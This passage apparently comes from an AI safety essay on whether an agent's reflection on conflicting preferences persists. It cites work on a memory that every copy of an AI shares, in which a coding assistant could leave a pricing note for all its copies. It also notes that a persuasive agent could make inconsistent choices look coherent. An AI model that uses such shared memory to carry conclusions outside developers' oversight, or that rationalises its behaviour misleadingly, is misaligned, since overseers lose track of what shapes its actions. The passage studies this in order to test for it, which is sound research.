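Even if an agent reached a sensible conclusion about a conflict between its preferences, thinking it through wouldn't change the model's weights. The next copy would start with the same preferences unless developers trained on the conclusion or the agent left a record of it. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss a memory that every copy of an AI can read and write to. If the coding assistant wrote "a minute is worth $1 in every job" in such a memory, all its copies could use that price from then on.

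If training continued with the old scores, copies that followed the note would do worse in both jobs and would learn to ignore it. Outside training, following the note would not lower any score, and the company might be glad to save the money, so the note could survive.

Reflection could also leave the assistant's choices unchanged. The assistant might decide that minutes before a demonstration really are more valuable, so its two prices never conflicted. People often defend their inconsistencies this way, and sometimes they are right. But an agent that argues well could make almost any pair of choices look consistent, so researchers would need to check whether it applied its explanation to new jobs, including ones where doing so lowered its score.
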